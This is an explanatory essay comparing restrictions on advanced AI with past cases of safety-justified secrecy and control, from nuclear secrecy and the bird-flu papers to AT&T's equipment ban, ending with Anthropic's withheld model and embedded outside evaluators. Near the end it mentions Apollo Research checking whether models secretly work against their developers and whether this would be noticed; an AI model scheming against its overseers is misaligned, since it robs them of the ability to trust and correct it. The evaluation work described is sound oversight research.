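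But chips limit the training of a model more than its use. Suppose training a model takes 50,000 chips for three months, and running one copy takes eight. A country that cannot buy enough chips could not train the model, but a criminal with eight could run a stolen or downloaded copy. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the criminal could run at once, which matters for an attack that needs thousands of copies. Chip controls work best when the weights are also secure, much as uranium controls worked best when the Soviet Union had no plutonium design.

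Controls on chips may also weaken faster than controls on nuclear material. A bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, and better engineering can only reduce that so far. The cost of training an AI model of a given quality, such as GPT-2, has fallen much more steeply. A limit on chips that stops a country from building today's best model may not stop it from building an equally capable one a few years later.

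The leading AI developers also have less time before rivals catch up. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime security. Rivals would be close behind, and a laboratory that had put off its safety research until the last moment would have almost no time to do it.

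Restricting AI also deprives the public of more than nuclear secrecy did. Hardly anyone outside a government had a legitimate use for a bomb design, and no city could use one to protect itself. A general-purpose model can help a doctor or a programmer, and Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders repair software. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review therefore reject direct copies of nuclear institutions, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also point out that governments agree much less about the dangers of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

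AI also differs from the bomb in who keeps the secrets. The American government owned its bombs and decided who could learn about them. Private companies own most leading AI models and earn money by selling access, so they have a reason to release models that a government lacks. They also have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, whether or not those methods are dangerous.

Dobrev's *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) shows where nuclear-style secrecy could lead when there is no material like uranium to control. He wants governments to restrict articles about AI algorithms to vetted readers, as the Soviet Union did with its secret journals. He also expects a ban on computers that let their owners run any program they like. His reasoning is consistent, because if a dangerous program can run on ordinary machines, a government has to control the machines to stop everyone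 from using it. But such a ban would affect almost everyone, whereas few people noticed the controls on uranium.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine a milder proposal, in which American agencies could classify dangerous AI research as they classify nuclear research. They favour the idea but expect serious trouble in court. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably protects research by companies to a lesser degree. An order against publishing a paper would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

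In the Progressive case, the government could point to bombs that had already destroyed cities. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 give the government more evidence, but they don't show that a particular research paper would cause a disaster. A description of a better training method is several steps away from any harm, and most of its readers would use it for harmless purposes.

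The government could more easily require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Even if it does, courts accept some licensing schemes that restrict speech if the government publishes clear standards, decides promptly, bears the burden of justifying a refusal and allows an appeal to a judge. The unpublished letter that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 would probably not have met the requirement for clear, published standards.

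Classification would also be harder to enforce than it was in 1940. Breit could control the publication of American fission research by writing to a few journal editors, but AI researchers in many countries post their papers online themselves. The value of secrecy also depends partly on where progress comes from. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if developers improve models mainly by making them larger, stolen ideas will help a rival less, because the rival will still lack the money and chips to use them. In that case, a government would gain more from helping companies guard their weights than from censoring their papers.

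## Biology: the Asilomar pause and the bird-flu papers

American physicists agreed to censor their fission research in 1940, during the Second World War. Biologists have faced similar decisions twice in peacetime. In 1974 they stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and resumed most of them the next year under safety rules. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu, but changed its mind within four months.

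### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s nobody knew how a bacterium would behave if it carried foreign DNA, such as DNA from a virus. According to *Trust in Science*, researchers worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins, and DNA from viruses that can cause cancer. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

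Scientists who wanted to do the experiments were the first to discuss these dangers. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured on his research. About eighty people then stayed up until midnight debating the hazards. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks.

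The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists, with some lawyers, physicians and journalists. They decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk of each experiment. *CRISPR as agent* describes their four levels of physical containment as the most significant outcome. The requirements ranged from little more than good laboratory habits for low-risk experiments to a specially built laboratory for high-risk ones. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

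In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines. It began to relax them at the end of the decade, after further research found no sign of the feared dangers.

### Why researchers kept to the pause

As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere observed the pause. Szilard's plan of 1939 had failed because one laboratory refused to join, and any voluntary pause can fail the same way. If 100 laboratories could do an experiment and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is less than 1 per cent. That chance rises to about 60 per cent if there are only ten laboratories, or to about 90 per cent if there are still 100 but each is 99.9 per cent likely to wait.

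A pause is easier to arrange in a small field because there are fewer people to persuade and most of them know one another. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter could expect to meet its signatories at the next conference. Funding probably mattered more, because most of the laboratories depended on NIH or a few similar public bodies, and a scientist who defied the pause risked losing the grant that paid for the work. No company yet sold a product made with recombinant DNA, and few people outside the reach of these funders had a reason to carry on.

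The terms were also easy to accept. Berg's letter covered only some experiments, and scientists could go on publishing, so they didn't have to give up credit for discoveries, as Joliot-Curie had feared he would in 1939. Scientists knew a conference would meet within months. Once the rules depended on risk, most laboratories could go back to work, and a scientist with a harmless experiment had little reason to oppose strict rules for dangerous ones.

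Some scientists still resented the precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought researchers should accept some risk instead.

Nobody can say whether the pause prevented any harm. NIH relaxed the rules and the disasters people had feared did not follow, which suggests that most of the experiments had been safe from the start. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart a line of research, but weak evidence that stopping made anyone safer. The scientists postponed experiments without hiding what they already knew, so it is also not an example of secrecy.

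### Who set the agenda

The organisers confined the 1975 conference to laboratory safety. They left out whether someone might use the technique to make weapons and whether it would lead to genetic engineering of human beings, a question people were already asking, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Berg had invited discussion of social and moral questions at the earlier meeting, so the organisers did not simply overlook them.

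The narrow agenda let participants agree in less than four days, but it left out the people most likely to do deliberate harm. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, despite having signed the 1972 treaty against them. A pause among scientists who published their work and relied on public grants could not have stopped that programme.

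Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The public had more say the following year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel heard evidence for months, then recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the research went ahead.

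### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate at 60 per cent, though *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that this figure leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. The virus very rarely spreads between people.

In 2011 two groups with NIH funding reported that they had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. Fouchier added to the alarm by calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

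Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts the US government set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Its members had security clearances but no power to stop publication. Before these papers, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals, and health authorities needed to know that it could. But a full account of the methods might help someone make such a virus.

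In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the findings without the key details, which researchers with a legitimate need could obtain separately. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for giving those researchers access. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

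The plan to withhold the details began to fail in February, when WHO brought together 22 experts in Geneva. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that they judged redaction "not viable" for these papers. They thought the complexity of national and international law would make it too difficult to create a system for sharing the restricted details quickly. The group was not neutral. *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists both lead researchers and representatives of their American funder among the participants.

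Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and voted on each paper separately.

| NSABB's advice | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Publish without key details (unanimous) | Publish without key details (unanimous) |
| March 2012 | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish the data, methods and conclusions after revision (12 to 6) |

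NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority no longer thought the papers would let anyone misuse the research in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They thought the findings could help health officials monitor wild viruses and prepare vaccines. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding information with public health benefits.

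The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently. They thought his altered viruses were about as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

New evidence explains only part of the reversal. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that the board had found redaction unworkable. There was no good international system for passing on the details, and no agency would take on the job. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that another member, CIDRAP director Michael Osterholm, accused NIH of slanting the agenda of the March meeting, and that NIH denied it. The government accepted the new advice on 20 April, and both papers were in print by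 the end of June.

### The missing system for sharing

Many of the laboratories that could have used the details were in countries where H5N1 was circulating, under different governments and laws. Someone would have had to decide which applicants were legitimate, check their credentials, and get them to promise not to share the details. Even then, a recipient could have forwarded or lost the document, and nobody could have taken it back.

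The whole board, including the dissenters, agreed that such a system was critically needed. But it would have had to exist before the papers were written, and the journals could not wait years for one. Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States could not have solved the problem by classifying the research, because it can classify only its own research.

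American officials concluded that they should step in earlier. By the time a scientist has written a paper, colleagues and reviewers may already have copies. Under a policy of March 2012, agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, starting with the proposal. Some scientists feared the extra work, but Holtcamp cites a survey of 3,444 NIH progress reports in which a first screening flagged only 2.9 per cent as possibly dual-use.

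### A licence to publish

The American government could only ask journals to hold back a paper. In 2005 it had asked one not to publish an analysis of a possible attack on the milk supply, but the journal published it anyway. The Dutch government could go further, because European rules require a licence to export certain technical information that could help someone make biological weapons. Dutch officials decided that Fouchier needed one to send his paper to an American journal. The government saw this as the only instrument available, according to a presentation that the United Nations disarmament office has put online (UNODA, 2021).

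The rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, found this inconsistent because Fouchier had elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison if he published without a licence. He applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012.

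Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists do not need a licence to publish. It lost in 2013. Two years later an appeals court annulled that ruling, reasoning that Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to appeal. The dispute ended without a final ruling on the main question, as did Bernstein's case over encryption and Legion's over Fable 5.

Van der Bruggen thought that Dutch scientists would still have to apply for a licence. He also pointed out that the rule was awkward, since a scientist might not need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though readers abroad could see the article within minutes. Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta before anyone mentioned a licence. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent commission to advise scientists on such research, but in 2014 the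 government decided that its own export and biosecurity offices were enough. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in 2017, where participants drew up a list of principles. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause.

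Other writers on AI draw on biosecurity more generally. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories set up boards to review catastrophic risks before the laboratories publish research or share models. They also suggest keeping sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives, an idea similar to Breit's 1940 plan to publish withheld papers later with their original dates. Shevlane and Dafoe use research on viruses to warn against treating AI like software. Some viruses, unlike most software flaws, are very hard to protect against, so publishing a way to make one may do little for defenders.

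AI development lacks most of the conditions that made the 1974 pause hold. Leading developers rely on investors and customers, and no single funder can discipline them all as NIH could discipline university laboratories. A developer that stops may also lose business to a rival within months. Wasil and colleagues warn that even if 90 per cent of groups are careful, the least careful 10 per cent may be the most likely to build and deploy powerful models.

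In one respect, an agreement to hold back is easier to keep in AI than in recombinant DNA research, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. If five companies are each 95 per cent likely to keep to an agreement, all five will do so about 77 per cent of the time, which is much better than the odds for 100 laboratories. But the advantage applies only to training new models, not to running weights that people have already downloaded. By contrast, a biologist always needs a physical laboratory to work with a dangerous organism.

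Developers could also copy the way the 1974 pause ended. Berg and his colleagues tied the pause to a conference, and NIH later loosened the rules as evidence came in. Anthropic set no end date for its restriction on Claude Mythos Preview. It could have named the test results that would end the restriction and asked outsiders to judge whether the model had achieved them.

The bird-flu dispute is less useful as an argument against withholding AI models. The NSABB gave up on redaction partly because it had no way to give details only to the people who needed them. A journal has to print the same text for every reader, but a developer that hosts its model can give a vaccine laboratory more access than the public has.

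This advantage disappears if the developer releases the weights. Even with a hosted model, the developer must decide who counts as a legitimate user. Deciding whether a flu laboratory in a country the United States distrusts qualifies would be as difficult as it was in 2012.

### Can a model help a beginner in the laboratory?

The case for restricting a model's help with biology depends on how much that help adds. Written instructions may not be enough for someone without laboratory skills. Holtcamp reports that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin.

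The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

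Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This result gives no sign that the models helped, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

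Other results give weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

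The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. When participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, the models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner could not easily recognise. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

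The trial does not show what a determined attacker could do. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The participants also did separate tasks instead of completing one project from start to finish. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might already have some training. The researchers warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

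The results also go out of date quickly. Recombinant DNA changed slowly enough that NIH could use several years of evidence to revise its rules. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with models from 2026. A developer that promised to keep a restriction until such a trial had shown the model to be safe would have to give researchers early access and wait several months, and a rival might release an equally capable model in the meantime.

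## Safety claims that protected the people making them

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 gave up work they wanted to do, whereas AT&T gave up nothing when it banned other companies' equipment from its telephone network. AT&T said the ban protected the network, but the ban also protected the company's income from the telephones it made and rented to customers.

### A cup on the mouthpiece

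AT&T and its associated companies, known as the Bell System, served most American telephone users. Their published terms, called tariffs, forbade customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and the companies could disconnect anyone who did.

From 1921, the Hush-A-Phone Corporation sold a cup that snapped on to a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. More than 125,000 went into use. After the telephone companies told sellers and users that the device broke the rules, some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the corporation complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between states. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later.

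AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that the cup was clumsy and would leave more telephones off the hook. The FCC called this "largely conjectural" and found that the cup did not damage the network. It still upheld the ban, because a speaker who pressed the cup to their face sounded quieter and less distinct to the person at the other end, which the FCC considered a harm to the public. The loss was as much as 13 decibels, which reduces sound power to about a twentieth.

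The appeals court disagreed. In *Hush-A-Phone Corp. v. United States* (1956), Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the cup affected only the two people on the call. AT&T accepted that customers could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and a hand might distort the voice more, since the Hush-A-Phone had a filter and air holes. Bazelon concluded that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The procedure also seemed unfair to him, because AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while Hush-A-Phone had to wait for permission.

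### The Carterfone

AT&T conceded little at first after 1956, which Tran (2019) describes in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* as a turning point in telecommunications. The FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not harm the network, its staff or other users, but the company's new terms of 1957 still banned equipment that connected the network to anything else. The FCC let these terms take effect and, when people asked about such equipment, cited the ban without questioning it.

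In 1959 Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Carter's company sold about 3,500 by 1966. When AT&T told its customers that they could lose their service for using one, Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the court referred the question of AT&T's ban to the FCC.

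AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network without controlling every part of it. If outsiders supplied some of the equipment, it said, responsibility for making everything work would be divided, and those suppliers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The argument was serious because a telephone is connected to equipment that other people use. A signal that is too strong can disturb a neighbour's call, and a faulty device can put a dangerous voltage on a line that someone is repairing.

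The FCC examiner who heard the evidence found the Carterfone harmless but thought AT&T's general ban was reasonable, because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found that nobody had shown this risk to be substantial. AT&T could still ban devices that did harm. It could also publish technical standards and revise them as the network improved, and owners would then have to rebuild outdated devices or stop using them.

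The commissioners struck down the whole ban, including as it applied to other companies' devices. AT&T may not have known that the Carterfone was harmless, but the commissioners considered this irrelevant because AT&T would have banned it anyway.

### From a ban to a technical standard

AT&T then allowed outside equipment, but customers generally had to connect it through a protective device rented from the telephone company. According to a later FCC decision, anything that sent dialling signals, including an ordinary telephone, also had to come from the company. AT&T made exceptions for certain military installations and for remote or hazardous places, so it evidently thought the risk was manageable there.

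In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connections could injure workers and disturb other people's service. But it judged that regulators could prevent these harms either with AT&T's protective devices or with technical standards and a system for certifying equipment.

Evidence from actual use was harder to interpret. In 1973, an association of state regulators and 17 state commissions reported on 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment had made telephone service worse. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the regulators had to get data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. Five weeks later, the FCC replied that the data did not show "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

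A count of faults is not enough to answer such a question. If 1,523 faults came from 100,000 devices, the rate would be about 1.5 per hundred, which would be high if AT&T's own equipment had a rate of 0.5 but low if it had a rate of 3. State regulators also had a reason for concern unrelated to damage, because income from renting equipment helped telephone companies keep local bills low.

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration scheme. Once a manufacturer showed that its equipment stayed within technical limits, such as those on voltage and signal strength, customers could plug it in without AT&T's protective device. State regulators and telephone companies challenged the scheme in court and lost. By the late 1970s it covered ordinary telephones.

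Households and businesses later connected millions of answering machines, fax machines and modems, and the network did not break down. The Benton Institute's *Any lawful device* gives the Carterfone case much of the credit for modern telecommunications. The registration scheme also deserves some credit, because it let people buy equipment and plug it in directly. The result shows that a technical standard could protect the network without a monopoly on telephones. The danger AT&T described may still have been real, since the scheme kept out equipment that exceeded the limits.

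### The accident report nobody read

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused to hand it over, even for the judge to read privately, and said that releasing it would harm national security. The judge therefore ruled for the widows.

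In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It held that the government can withhold evidence that would expose military secrets. A judge must decide whether the claim is justified, but should not insist on seeing the evidence if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger of exposing such secrets. None of the justices read the report. The government let the widows question surviving crew members, and the widows settled for less than the first judge had awarded.

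The Air Force later declassified the report, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the lack of heat shields that Air Force instructions required. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court.

A federal appeals court rejected the accusation in 2005. The judges thought the Air Force could have been worried about revealing details of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. That is the government's best defence, and it is plausible for 1953, when even an account of missing heat shields might have helped an enemy judge the condition of American bombers. But the report was also embarrassing to the Air Force and useful to the widows. A judge who had read it in private could have weighed both possible motives for secrecy at the time, and might have released the part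 about the heat shields.

### Repairs that only the manufacturer may do

Manufacturers of phones, appliances and other products often make independent repair difficult. They may refuse to sell parts or provide manuals, or use software that rejects a replacement part. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked them to justify these restrictions and reported to Congress in *Nixing the Fix* (2021).

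Manufacturers cited the danger of lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire if punctured. There was some basis for this. In 2011 an iPhone overheated on an Australian airliner, and investigators found that a loose screw left inside by an unauthorised repairer had punctured the battery. Manufacturers also said that independent repairers might steal customers' data or weaken a device's security, and that customers would blame the manufacturer for a bad repair.

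The FTC found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. It had no data showing that independent repairers misused customers' information more often than authorised ones. One fire shows that a bad repair can be dangerous, but not that authorised repairers make fewer mistakes. Some restrictions, such as withholding manuals, may even add to the danger, because a manual that shows how to remove a battery safely should help repairers avoid puncturing it.

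### Four warning signs

These cases suggest four questions to ask when someone defends a restriction on grounds of safety.

| | AT&T's ban | The B-29 report | Repair limits | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claimant gain? | Yes, from renting telephones | Yes, by withholding evidence from people suing it | Yes, from repairs and new sales | Yes, from publicity, but at some cost in sales |
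| Can outsiders inspect the evidence? | Yes, at FCC hearings | No, not even the judges | Partly: the FTC asked, but received little | Partly: a British government institute tested the model, but most flaws were secret |
| Would a narrower remedy work? | Yes, technical standards | Probably: a judge could have read the report privately | Often: manuals, parts and training | Only if safeguards can block dangerous requests |
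| What would end the restriction? | Nothing in AT&T's terms | No date or review | Usually nothing | Better safeguards, in Anthropic's own judgement |

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common when a claim is false than when it is true. A company's profit from a safety claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, because companies usually have a financial interest in what they say about their own products. Refusing an inspection that the company could safely allow can be stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 95 per cent of companies with false safety claims would profit from them, as would 80 per cent of those with true ones. Someone who began undecided, at 50 per cent, should then put the chance that a profitable claim is false at 54 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of companies with false claims refuse such an inspection, but only 15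 per cent of those with true claims do. A refusal alone would raise the chance from 50 to 80 per cent.

Secrecy is a warning sign only if inspection would be safe. Inspection would have been safe for Anthropic's test on patched Firefox flaws, but not for its reports on unpatched ones.

AT&T banned other companies' products and sold more telephones as a result. Anthropic withheld its own model, Mythos Preview, and a company that does this gives customers a reason to buy from a rival. The comparison with AT&T is closer when a developer asks the government to restrict everyone's models, especially if that developer could comply more easily than its competitors.

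### The charges against Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused the company of repeating what OpenAI had done with GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he called the routine "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Dario Amodei and others at Anthropic had worked on OpenAI's 2019 announcement. Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warnings, and he suggested that the release came just as customers were cutting their spending on AI.

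The timing partly supports Marcus, because Anthropic had only recently said that no company's safeguards were strong enough for such a release. But a head start for defenders is meant to be temporary, so a later release does not show that the warning was false. Anthropic also restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. Unlike in 2019, an outside body had tested the withheld model's ability to attack computer networks before the public release.

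The restriction probably cost Anthropic money, through lost sales and the free use it promised Glasswing's members. The publicity may have been worth more than that, particularly if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve everyone. Outsiders cannot tell from its revenue whether it gained or lost overall, because revenue was growing quickly for several reasons.

The Financial Times compared how often Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives warned about AI in official statements, articles and social media posts, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). About 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Dario Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. Some technologists blamed Anthropic's warnings for the export controls on its models in June.

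The count shows that Anthropic talks about danger much more than its rival, but a sincere company and a cynical one could both talk this way. If the critics are right about the export controls, the warnings helped take Anthropic's newest products off the market for more than two weeks. Warnings meant as advertising would then have hurt the company, though Anthropic may not have expected that. Critics also suspected that the government was punishing the company for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, in which case the warnings may have mattered less.

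David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open models. The DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, is known for its queues, and Sacks expected an AI regulator to make models wait for approval while China's developers carried on.

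Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

These exemptions are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to burden every small company. They are weaker evidence about start-ups that become serious competitors, which lose the exemption just as they begin to threaten Anthropic. The effect would depend on the rule. A requirement to publish test results would be cheap for any company able to train a leading model, but a licence that took a year to obtain could protect the companies that already had one.

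Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that regulation is not the main reason a few companies dominate car making. His examples show that safety rules can coexist with competition, but a regulator can also protect a monopoly for years, as the FCC did when it defended AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone until a court overruled the agency. Sacks may gain from lighter rules as an investor in technology companies, but that doesn't settle the question either.

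### What the embedded evaluators can see

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators' weak bargaining position with the companies they assess.

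Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to assessors having other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs.

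On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined confidential details from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

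OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
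| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule might keep a worried employee silent, especially because OpenAI had recently dismissed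 three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. The terms also give assessors some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee has said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none of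 them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may question. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The article also notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they judged less reliable than human researchers. More access would therefore help only if assessors also had enough time and staff to use it.

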